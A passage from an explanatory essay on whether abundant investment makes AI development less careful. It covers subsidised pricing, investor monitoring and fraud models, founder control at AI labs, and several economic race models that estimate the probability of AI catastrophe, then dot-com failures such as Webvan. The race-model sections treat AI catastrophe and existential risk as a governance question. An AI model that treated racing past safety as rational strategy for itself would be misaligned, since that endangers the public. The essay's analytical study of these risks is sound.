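So investors in a boom will fund a company that says it will take its time. It is hard to imagine them doing so in 2009, when money was scarce. But Safe Superintelligence's investors funded it in advance rather than rescuing it, and the power law would lead them to do that whether or not they cared about safety. The company has published little about its methods, and outsiders cannot tell whether it uses the time for testing. Its plan may also change. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do.

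Sutskever's reputation also gave investors much of the evidence they would normally get from a product. They could believe that the chance he was a capable founder was close to 100%, far above the 26% in the example. An unknown founder who planned the same two years of testing would look to them much like the founder of a poor project.

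## How easy money weakens signals from customers and investors

Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so only its investors can press it to change course. Most AI companies also depend on customers, who can cancel their subscriptions. The claim's third premise is that abundant money weakens the signals from both groups, because it lets companies subsidize prices to keep dissatisfied customers and makes investors less careful about what they fund.

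### Prices below cost

Suppose an AI assistant costs $30 a month per customer to provide. It has 100 customers, of whom 50 would pay up to $40 and 50 up to $60. An update then makes the assistant invent facts, which lowers its value to every customer by $15. If the company charges $30, the 50 customers who now value the assistant at $25 cancel, and the company loses half its revenue. If investors' money lets the company charge $10, nobody cancels, so the company can't tell from its sales that the assistant's answers have become less reliable.

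A competitor changes the result. Suppose another company offers an equally useful assistant without the fault, and customers can switch freely.

| Price of the faulty assistant | Price of the reliable one | Customers who keep the faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | Not on sale | 50 |
| $10 | Not on sale | 100 |
| $30 | $30 | 0 |
| $10 | $30 | 100 |
| $10 | $10 | 0 |

If a fault costs customers $15, a rich, careless company can offer a $20 discount and leave a careful competitor that has to cover its costs with no customers. But if investors subsidise both companies equally, customers still choose the reliable product. Subsidies therefore weaken the signal from customers most when careless companies have more money than careful ones. When every company has plentiful money, subsidies mainly distort the choice between using AI and doing without it.

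A flat monthly subscription weakens the signal further, because each additional question costs the customer nothing. Someone who would not pay five cents for an answer may still ask for it, so heavy use is poor evidence of satisfaction.

Companies can also learn from complaints, surveys and the share of users who come back. Low prices help with this by attracting more users, who will find more faults. But a complaint from a customer who keeps paying doesn't make the company run out of money sooner, so managers can put off dealing with it. Charging full prices would also do little to protect people who aren't customers. The customers of a deepfake tool, for example, may be happy with it even when it harms the people depicted.

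### What AI companies charge and what they spend

Whether AI companies sell below cost depends on which costs count. The narrowest measure includes only the computing needed to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its leading model and spent $4 billion on running its models, a gross margin of around 30%. Other software businesses typically have margins of 70–80%. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to a similar 33% in 2025.

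Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI companies effectively lose money on every complex query and that cheap consumer subscriptions are among the products they subsidise most. Both accounts could be right if light users' fees cover the cost of serving heavy users. Businesses also use the cheap personal plans, which accounted for 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026, according to data from the spending-management company Ramp cited by Axios.

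A wider measure includes staff and the training of new models. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Its customers therefore paid for at most 37% of what it spent. Lorica found that Anthropic earned about $0.40 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the quarter that ended in June 2026, with training included. It made an operating profit of $974 million in that quarter. For the next quarter, Euronews reported an operating loss, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which leaves out some costs.

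Investors' money weakens the signal from customers when it lets a company charge less than it otherwise would have to. In the long run, the price without that money would have to cover training, because a company that stopped training new models would lose its customers. By this standard, the claim that investors subsidise AI fits Anthropic much better in 2025 than in 2026, although some plans could still lose money without this showing in the average.

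A low price can also reflect low running costs rather than a subsidy. Dubach reports that a small model in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests at $0.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input, compared with $3 for Sonnet. If a model is cheap to run, its low price gives dissatisfied customers an alternative.

### Why investors check less in good times

Investors could notice problems that customers miss, but only if they look. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) uses a model to explain why even rational investors look less closely when they expect most firms to be good. Fraud here means misreporting a firm's results to make the firm look like a better investment.

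In the model, funding a good firm earns the investor a profit on average, and funding a bad one brings a loss. The investor sees a free but unreliable report on each firm and can then refuse it, fund it, or pay for a check that reveals the truth. Suppose a good firm earns the investor 4, a bad one loses 5, and a check costs 1. If the investor thinks there is a 30% chance that the firm is bad, a check saves 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average and is worth its price. If the chance is only 10%, a check saves 0.5, so the investor does better to skip it. In general, skipping the check pays when the probability that the firm is good exceeds

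1 − *m*/*N*,

where *m* is the cost of the check and *N* is the loss on a bad firm. Here that is 80%.

Managers of bad firms also want funding, because they enjoy running a company. They can improve their chance of a strong report by lying, though this takes effort and risks punishment. Suppose 80% of good firms have strong reports, compared with 20% of honest bad firms and 60% of bad firms that lie. The model then gives the following pattern.

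| Share of firms that are good | Investor's response to a strong report | Investor's response to a weak report | Bad firms that lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Check or refuse | Check or refuse | None |
| 50–75% | Sometimes check | Check or refuse | Some |
| 75–89% | Fund | Check | All |
| 89–94% | Fund | Sometimes check | Some |
| Above 94% | Fund | Fund | None |

Fraud peaks in fairly good times, when investors fund firms that report strong results and check the rest. In bad times, investors check even the firms that look strong, so lying doesn't help. When optimism is highest, bad firms don't need to lie because investors fund even the firms that look weak. With these figures, the average firm is worth funding once 56% of firms are good, but all bad firms lie only when the share of good firms is between 75% and 89%.

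Cheaper checks do not solve the problem. If a check costs 0.5 instead of 1, investors stay alert for longer, but the range in which every bad firm lies moves up to 87–95%. More informative reports can also increase fraud, because bad firms have more reason to fake a strong report when investors trust it more. If investors and customers came to rely on published safety tests, fraud could increase in the same way, because a careless AI company would gain more by faking its results.

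Fraud comes to light when the boom ends, because investors' beliefs lag behind events. Suppose investors still think 85% of firms are good when the true share has dropped to 45%. Of every 100 applicants, they expect to fund 9 bad firms without a check, but they actually fund 33, almost half of all the firms they fund unchecked. They discover this when those firms fail to repay them, and false reports delay the discovery by making the economy look healthier than it is.

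Povel and colleagues see this pattern in the 1990s. Investors were so optimistic about internet firms that the firms had little need to lie, and few were later accused of fraud. Investors were a little more critical of telecommunications firms, and several of those, including WorldCom and Qwest, were later accused of misleading accounting. The comparison fits the model but doesn't test it, because nobody measured how optimistic investors were about each industry.

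The model is also about optimism rather than the amount of money, since its investors can always fund a firm they like. Abundant capital would reduce checking in this way only if it came with high expectations, as it usually does in a boom. Competition between investors could add to the effect, because an investor who takes the time to check thoroughly may lose the deal to another. In the model, raising the cost of a check from 1 to 2 lowers the point at which investors stop checking from 80% to 60%.

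### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that offered to build apps with the help of AI, shows how far a start-up's reported sales can differ from its real ones. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its work AI did. Most of its roughly $450 million in funding came after that report, from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. After a review in 2025, new managers cut reported revenue for the previous two years to about a quarter of the earlier figures. A lender seized $37 million from the company's accounts, and the company entered insolvency in May.

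The company's own revision shows that the sales figures were badly wrong, but it doesn't prove fraud, which requires intent. Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian media company, had billed each other for similar amounts to inflate sales. VerSe denied this. There is much weaker support for a popular story that 700 engineers in India had pretended to be an AI, which spread from a social media post and was disputed by former employees.

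Investors may have checked Builder.ai's accounts and been misled by them, so the case is only suggestive evidence of weak checking. But the 2019 report was public, and large investors still put in more money after it. The main victims were investors, lenders, staff and customers with unfinished apps, so this is an example of investors missing business risk. They would presumably be worse at noticing a danger that cost them nothing.

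### What investors' attention changes

The effect of monitoring is hard to measure because investors may give the most attention to companies that were going to succeed anyway. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, addressed this problem by studying new airline routes. In 1988, for example, Delta introduced a direct flight between Boston and Salt Lake City, which made it easier for an investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to visit a drug company in Salt Lake City, for reasons unrelated to the company.

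Their data cover 22,986 US start-ups and 3,158 lead investors (usually those most involved in overseeing a company) from 1977 to 2006. New routes shortened the round trip between investor and company by an average of 126 minutes for 1,131 pairs. The researchers compared these pairs with others and controlled for local booms in both cities. After a new route opened, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, with 5.8% more citations per patent. Their chance of listing on a stock exchange in a given year rose by about one percentage point.

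Most of the effect came from lead investors, as one would expect if their visits mattered. Of 306 venture capitalists surveyed, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies. But visiting investors both advise managers and check on them, and the study cannot separate the two. It also measured inventions and successful sales of shares, not harm to others. Investors who visit more often might ask about safety tests or press for an earlier release.

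*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studies what happens when investors spread their attention over more companies. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet, so new software companies no longer had to buy their own servers. For the years 2002 to 2010, the paper compares eight industries that benefited, such as software and retail, with 19 that gained little, such as semiconductors.

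First funding rounds in the industries that benefited shrank by 15% to 27% relative to other industries. The number of start-ups that received a first investment rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, compared with a rise from 350 to 450 elsewhere. Under this strategy, which venture capitalists call "spray and pray," investors were 14% to 21% less likely to take a board seat, backed younger and less experienced founders, and abandoned more companies after the first round. The companies that did raise a second round rose in value by 15% to 20% more than similar ones in other industries.

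Investors began overseeing companies less because start-ups had become cheaper to launch, not because capital was abundant, so the change is only indirect evidence of what abundant capital does. It does show that investors will knowingly give up oversight when small investments in many companies pay better. They still selected among companies, and dropped more of them at the second funding round. But they judged them by early signs of commercial success, so a start-up with careless practices and fast-growing sales would have done well.

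Investors are less likely to spread their attention too thin in the largest AI deals of 2026, because an investor with billions of dollars in one company has the resources to watch it closely. However, the founders may not have to listen to that investor.

### Founders who keep control

Investors in a typical US start-up gain influence as it grows. In *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) found that founders control the typical board at first, but after the second funding round, independent directors on the median board hold the deciding vote between founders and investors.

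Founders can resist this when several investors want the same deal. Janeway and colleagues describe work by Ewens and Farre-Mensa, who attribute the growth in funding for mature start-ups partly to looser securities laws and conclude that founders used their stronger bargaining position to keep their companies private for longer.

Thinking Machines Lab is an extreme case. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025, and within months it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. UnHerd remarked that nobody quite knew what the company did. Murati reportedly had one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares reportedly carried 100 times as many votes as ordinary shares, and the team had let Murati cast those votes.

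On those terms, the other directors could not make Murati test a product for longer, even if they all wanted to. The investors also could not easily threaten to withhold the next round, since $2 billion would last a small company for years. They gave up this power before they had seen a product. Investors in the crypto exchange FTX similarly gave up power by investing without seats on its board. The terms probably reflect Murati's reputation as well as the amount of money available, but a reputation gives a founder more bargaining power when more investors are competing.

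### Monitoring for returns or for harm

Even an investor with time, information and votes may not use them to protect outsiders. Povel and colleagues point out that their investors are looking for good investments, not for fraud as such. The same logic applies to safety. Suppose a careless firm's accidents cost other people 50 but reduce the investor's profit by only 0.5. A check that costs 1 is then never worthwhile for the investor, even one who is almost certain that the firm is careless. Cheaper checks and more board seats would therefore do little for the victims unless the firm had to pay for more of the harm.

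Some investors have promised to consider safety. In November 2023, more than 35 venture capital firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments drafted by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs, agreeing to encourage the companies they fund to forecast risks and test their products. A company that ignored this encouragement would not automatically lose its funding, so the commitments put little pressure on a founder who has other offers.

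Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, set up a joint safety board with OpenAI to review powerful models before release. But Microsoft was also in a hurry to use those models, and an investor that sells the product has its own reasons to skip a safety check. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed, after first denying it, that its Bing search engine had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board reviewing it first.

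If investors focus mostly on returns, founder control can protect a company's cautious decisions from them. Suppose a three-month delay would cost shareholders $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm to other people. Investors with a majority of the votes would probably refuse the delay, but founders with a majority could accept it. Newspapers have used a similar arrangement. The family that controls the New York Times holds special voting shares, partly to protect the paper's independence.

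Anthropic's planned listing relies on the same idea. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If so, the freedom to be cautious costs Anthropic's owners money, and plentiful capital makes that cost easier to bear.

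The freedom belongs mainly to Anthropic's founders. Mowshowitz concludes that a special class of shares will let them run the company more or less indefinitely. Together with employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also does not depend on its next funding round, since by Mowshowitz's count it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

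Outsiders therefore can't easily force the founders to release a product early or hold one back. Whether that makes Anthropic safer depends on what the founders choose. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

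## Why extra money can reward speed over caution

Anthropic may refuse to slow down unless its rivals do, because a company that slows down alone can lose its lead. In race models, rival developers divide their resources between speed and safety, and the fear of losing the lead can make the whole industry less careful than any developer would like. These models are also relevant to the claim's fourth premise, that abundant money rewards speed over caution. In most of them, money that funds additional rivals makes AI more dangerous, but money for a few existing developers can make it safer.

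### The first race model

Most of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity (*e*) measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

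If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that gives up a little safety gains *se*/*µ* per unit from its better chance of winning. It loses 1/*n* per unit from the added danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows every capability, the risk rises to 67% and 83%, because the leader can see how close its nearest rival is and gives up safety to stay ahead.

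Money affects risk in the model through teams' capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which presents a later version of the model, treats capability as dependent on a firm's talent, money and other resources. If extra money doubles every team's capability, and so doubles *µ*, the risk in the version without information falls from 50% to zero for two teams, and to 60% for five. A boom that doubled capability but also raised the number of teams from two to five would increase the risk from 50% to 60%.

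### More money per firm, or more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above the human level. Each firm splits its resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This happens even if the industry's total resources stay the same, so ten firms with $10 billion each would be more dangerous than two with $50 billion each.

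In this model, more money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms, and extra money can reduce the risk because they spend some of it on safety. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway, and extra money increases the risk.

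Firms can rationally race to build AGI even when winning has a negative expected value, because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe. Suppose safe AGI would bring the winner $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost every firm $200 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × $100 billion − 0.4 × $200 billion = −$20 billion, while the expected value of losing to a rival is −$80 billion. Each firm would rather win than lose, although all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

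This may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm can favour common rules out of self-interest, because they free it from the pressure to keep up with rivals.

It is hard to tell which side of the critical number the AI industry is on, because that depends on the probability of catastrophe and the value of winning, and nobody has measured either.

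### Whether shared ruin deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when firms deploy. The model compares the firm that deploys first with the one that follows. Let *V* be the value of the AI, *I* the cost of investing in it, *q* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each firm and *S* the follower's share of the market. The leader expects

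(1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower expects

*SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a firm compares leading with following. The firm deploys as soon as *V* reaches

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*q*].

If the investment costs $10 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing, firms deploy once the AI is worth $12.5 billion. They do so whether a disaster would cost each firm a billion dollars or a trillion. If it would cost a trillion, a firm without rivals would wait until the AI was worth $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region, because firms in it deploy even though they expect to lose money.

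The trigger is proportional to the cost of investment, so firms deploy sooner when capital is cheaper. If *I* falls to $5 billion, the trigger falls to $6.25 billion. In practice the remaining cost may be even lower, because a developer has already spent most of the money by the time its model is ready to release.

But the disaster term cancels only because Tan assumes that waiting doesn't make a disaster less likely. That is true if the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, but not if the rival would also wait. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it.

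*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes those remarks and asks what prevents such a pause. In its model, two firms develop a technology that never becomes less dangerous as it advances, and each can stop for good at any time. When the danger is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both eventually stop. If they learn this too slowly, or each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, both may continue until disaster strikes.

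A second model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady speed. Low danger leads only to racing and high danger only to restraint, while in between either can happen. So the size of the danger can deter firms after all, provided they can watch and answer each other. Starting level with each other and with safety research, both firms do better by keeping to the pace of safety research than by racing if the effective yearly hazard is at least

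(1 − *g*)*m*,

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, and *m* is the yearly growth in profits when both firms advance at full speed. If *g* is one half and profits would grow by 8% a year, the hazard has to reach 4% a year. If they would grow by 16%, it has to reach 8%. Investors fund AI most generously when they expect profits to grow fast, and firms with the same expectation need a greater danger to hold them back.

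### Cheap computing power

AI companies spend much of their investors' money on computing power, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what happens when it becomes cheaper. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*).

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing is. The safety level *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to more computing. The crucial number is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. Among identical developers, cheaper computing lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and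 raises it if *θ* is smaller.

If a developer uses *c* times as much computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). For example, if a developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and it uses 16 times as much computing, the chance falls to about 5% when *θ* is 0.5 but rises to about 18% when *θ* is 1.5. Extra money can therefore make a disaster more or less likely, depending on *θ*, a property of the technology that nobody has established for the most advanced AI.

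Cheaper computing for only one developer has a different effect. Unless *θ* is low, a small subsidy reduces overall safety, but a large enough one brings the chance of a disaster close to zero. Once its rivals can't keep up, the subsidised developer can win while being careful. This assumes it races only to beat the others. If it also profits from having its AI sooner, it still has a reason to hurry.

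Another result implies that investors who fund a careful company to make AI safer can end up doing the opposite. Giving cheaper computing to a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but giving it to one that takes safety only somewhat more seriously often does harm, because the extra resources intensify the competition without creating a lead large enough to end it.

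Jensen and colleagues could not prove their results algebraically, so they checked them by computer for many combinations of parameter values. Developers in their model cannot enter or leave the race, so it omits the rivals that an investment boom might create. More money also does not always buy more computing. If chip makers cannot expand production for a year, doubling every developer's budget may mostly raise the price of chips.

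### How many rivals, and how evenly matched

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of additional rivals. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to use for making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, so a month's delay can reduce the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. A lab accepts another month only if the reduction is at least

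*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*w*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values money for each month it has to wait), *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *w* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. The first term increases with the number of labs because each counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The second reflects what a lab can win from its rivals.

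| Labs | Reduction in hazard required per month of delay | Computing used for research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

For three labs at 75%, the required reduction is about two percentage points of probability. The three-lab row is an assumption taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The other two rows are results, calculated on the assumption that the industry's total danger at any given pace stays the same as labs join. If each new lab adds danger of its own, the existing labs may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

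Gan's formula also separates the price of capital from its amount. The table uses a discount rate of 3% a year, but start-up investors usually want far more. At 25% a year, with everything else unchanged, three labs would require a reduction of about 13% for each month of delay. If abundant capital lowered the rate to 15%, they would require 11% and be more willing to wait. But if it also funded a fourth lab, the figure would rise to 14%, more than cancelling the effect of the lower rate.

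The models differ in almost every detail, but in all those that vary resources or the number of rivals, the effect of money depends on how many firms receive it and how evenly it is divided. Funding in 2026 is concentrated in a few companies, which limits the number of well-funded rivals, but the leaders are closely matched. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised enormous sums, and Google competes with them without needing venture capital. None of the three has the overwhelming advantage that makes a subsidy safe in Jensen and colleagues' model. Their situation is closer to the case in which small differences in speed matter most.

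### Testing the assumptions

Race models, in which speed and safety compete for the same resources, are often wrong about ordinary faults, because customers want an assistant that doesn't invent facts or delete files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. It finds that research on possible catastrophes, which customers don't pay for, is neglected. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise predicts that a race would draw time and resources away from safety research.

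A rich company can hire more testers and run many tests at once, but it can't shorten a test that requires watching a model's behaviour for three months. Abundant capital can therefore end the competition for money without easing the competition for time. A company short of cash has an additional reason to hurry, as Lin's model shows, but a rich one still loses ground to its rivals while it waits.

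The assumption that the first firm takes most of the prize may also be wrong. RAND describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI disappears, as with earlier technologies, and another in which AGI is different enough for the leader to stay ahead permanently. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. This assumption strongly affects the models' results. In Gan's model, making a head start half as decisive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and making it twice as decisive raises it to 81%. In Tan's model, giving the follower a quarter of the market doubles the value at which firms deploy.

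So far, leads in AI have been short, and newer companies have overtaken most of the start-ups that were front-runners in early 2024. Abundant capital can shorten leads further by helping rivals catch up, which makes being first less valuable. But if investors offer the next $50 billion to whichever company has the best model this year, being first is worth a lot even when customers can switch the following month.

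Most race models also assume that firms know how dangerous their technology is, but real developers disagree widely. Gan's main case uses a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, while the surveys Gan cites of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough for two careful firms to make opposite decisions. The most optimistic firm can then set the pace for everyone. If each firm has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three firms and 65% with ten.

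A firm that worries about the danger won't necessarily slow down either. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, it will see winning as a way to protect the world. In Tan's model, if a disaster would cost the firm $1 trillion, the five-point difference adds $50 billion to the value of being first. That is five times the investment in the earlier example, so the firm would deploy first even if the AI itself were worth nothing.

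### Why investors want speed

Limited liability and the reliance on a few huge winners strengthen each other in a race. For example, three equally advanced companies might be racing to release a product. The first to do so will be worth $300 billion and the other two $20 billion each, so each company's shares are worth about $113 billion on average. One company can raise its chance of coming first from a third to a half by skipping three months of tests, but this creates a 2% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it and cost other people $5 trillion.

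Skipping the tests raises the company's expected value to 0.98 × $160 billion, or about $157 billion. Its shareholders gain about $43 billion, almost entirely at the expense of the other two companies. If the shareholders had to pay for the harm, the expected bill of $100 billion would make the tests worthwhile, but limited liability means they lose only the company.

Suppose instead that the first company will be worth $130 billion and the others $105 billion each. The average value, the danger and the limit on liability are the same as before, but the shareholders gain less than $2 billion by skipping the tests. A lawsuit or a few lost customers could easily outweigh that gain. Nearly all of the reward for speed therefore comes from concentrating the prize in one winner.

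Venture funds have a further reason to accept the gamble, because they expect most of their companies to fail anyway. An extra 2% chance of bankruptcy matters little to them, though it may matter more to a founder with only one company. Abundant capital lets investors act on this preference in more companies, but it does not create the preference.

An investor that owns equal stakes in all three companies has the opposite incentive. It gains nothing when one of them wins at the others' expense, and it loses money if one goes bankrupt, so it would rather they all ran the tests. Microsoft is close to that position because it has backed OpenAI and agreed to invest in Anthropic. But it also sells computing to AI companies, so it sells more when they race faster.

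### Limiting money as a remedy

If extra money speeds up development, governments could tax or ration what firms spend it on, especially computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this can backfire when only a few firms compete, because taking resources away may lead them to cut safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. The school's account also describes how a public AI project that puts safety first could encourage private firms to be more cautious. In Jensen and colleagues' model, raising the price of computing for everyone helps only if systems become much harder to make safe as they improve.

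Limiting the number of firms has drawbacks that these models mostly leave out. Customers would have less choice and might pay more, and critics of government intervention warn that a limit would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

A deposit could restore some of the liability that bankruptcy removes. Tan proposes that a developer put up a deposit before deploying an AI and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the earlier example, if the developer would lose a $100 billion deposit if its AI proved unsafe, the minimum value at which it deploys would rise from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion. Only a company with plenty of capital could afford such a deposit, so this remedy works better when money is abundant.

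Investors could also pay one company to go slowly and hope that others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if the commitment is credible. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to that level would lower it to 6%. If the prize for winning were smaller, the rivals might respond to a modest cut by one lab by speeding up.

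No such rule exists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising safety controls and audits, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits might lead the labs to spend more on safety, but even if every lab put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the labs would also move computing from customers to research.

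Gan's rule would limit the share of its computing that each lab uses for research. The model gives every lab the same amount of computing, but real companies can raise money and buy more. In the model, four times as much computing doubles the pace of progress if the share stays the same, so a rule meant to work during an investment boom would have to limit the amount of computing used for research as well as the share.

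## What the dot-com and crypto busts removed

Even without a rule limiting development, investors could slow the AI race by withdrawing their money, as they did from internet companies in 2000 and cryptocurrency in 2022. If abundant capital protects risky practices, a bust should end some of them. In both busts, though, companies that lost money were more likely to fail than companies that harmed people.

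### Growing first and earning later

Many internet companies of the late 1990s followed a "get big fast" strategy. They spent heavily to win customers before their rivals could, accepted large losses, and expected their size to make them profitable later. The strategy can work where each new user makes a service more valuable to the others, as on an auction site. A grocery delivery service gains less from size, although each delivery costs less when customers live close together.

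Webvan, a California grocery delivery company, is the best-known failure. It opened in June 1999 and within weeks had hired an engineering firm to build 26 automated warehouses for $1 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco*. When Webvan went public that November, its market value briefly reached $7.6 billion.

Demand was far too low for such a plan. In early 2001 Webvan's oldest warehouse, in Oakland, handled about 2,160 orders a day, Knowledge at Wharton reported at the time. The warehouse needed 3,000 to break even and had room for 8,000. About half the people who tried the service never used it again. In 2000 Webvan lost $453 million on sales of $178 million. It began 2001 with $212 million, enough for about two more quarters, and closed in July. Knowledge at Wharton estimated that the company had used up more than $1.2 billion, while the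 Las Vegas Sun put its total losses at $830 million.

Investors encouraged the rush. David Beirne of the venture firm Benchmark Capital said that "in order to raise the money, we had to promise investors rapid growth." Webvan's *Form 10-K/A* (2001) lists Beirne as a director from October 1997, so closer oversight by investors would not necessarily have slowed the company.

Webvan's high share price also helped it buy a rival, HomeGrocer, in September 2000. HomeGrocer used simpler, cheaper warehouses, and some observers thought it had better prospects. Webvan paid with $1.1 billion of its own shares, which were worth less than $17 million by the following May, according to The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001). Abundant capital can thus weaken market selection by letting a badly run company buy a better one.

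The British supermarket chain Tesco took a slower route. It began its online service in 1996 with one shop, filled orders from the shelves of its existing stores and charged for delivery. By 2001 its online sales were about $420 million a year, and its grocery deliveries were profitable. But Tesco had $32 billion in total annual sales and didn't have to promise rapid growth, so its success also fits the rival account, in which wealth lets firms be cautious.

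When Webvan failed, its investors lost their money and most of its 2,000 employees lost their jobs. Its customers got cheap groceries while it operated. The high risk was to the business, so we can learn little from its failure about how markets treat companies that endanger the public.

### How many internet companies survived

Most internet companies were much smaller than Webvan, and many outlived the bust. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) starts with 1,142 funding requests sent to a single venture fund. It excludes ventures that never launched a product or did not depend on the internet, and a few with incomplete data. Of the remaining 788 firms, 48% still offered their service in 2004, either independently or under a new owner. The study estimates that 47% of firms closed within five years of starting.

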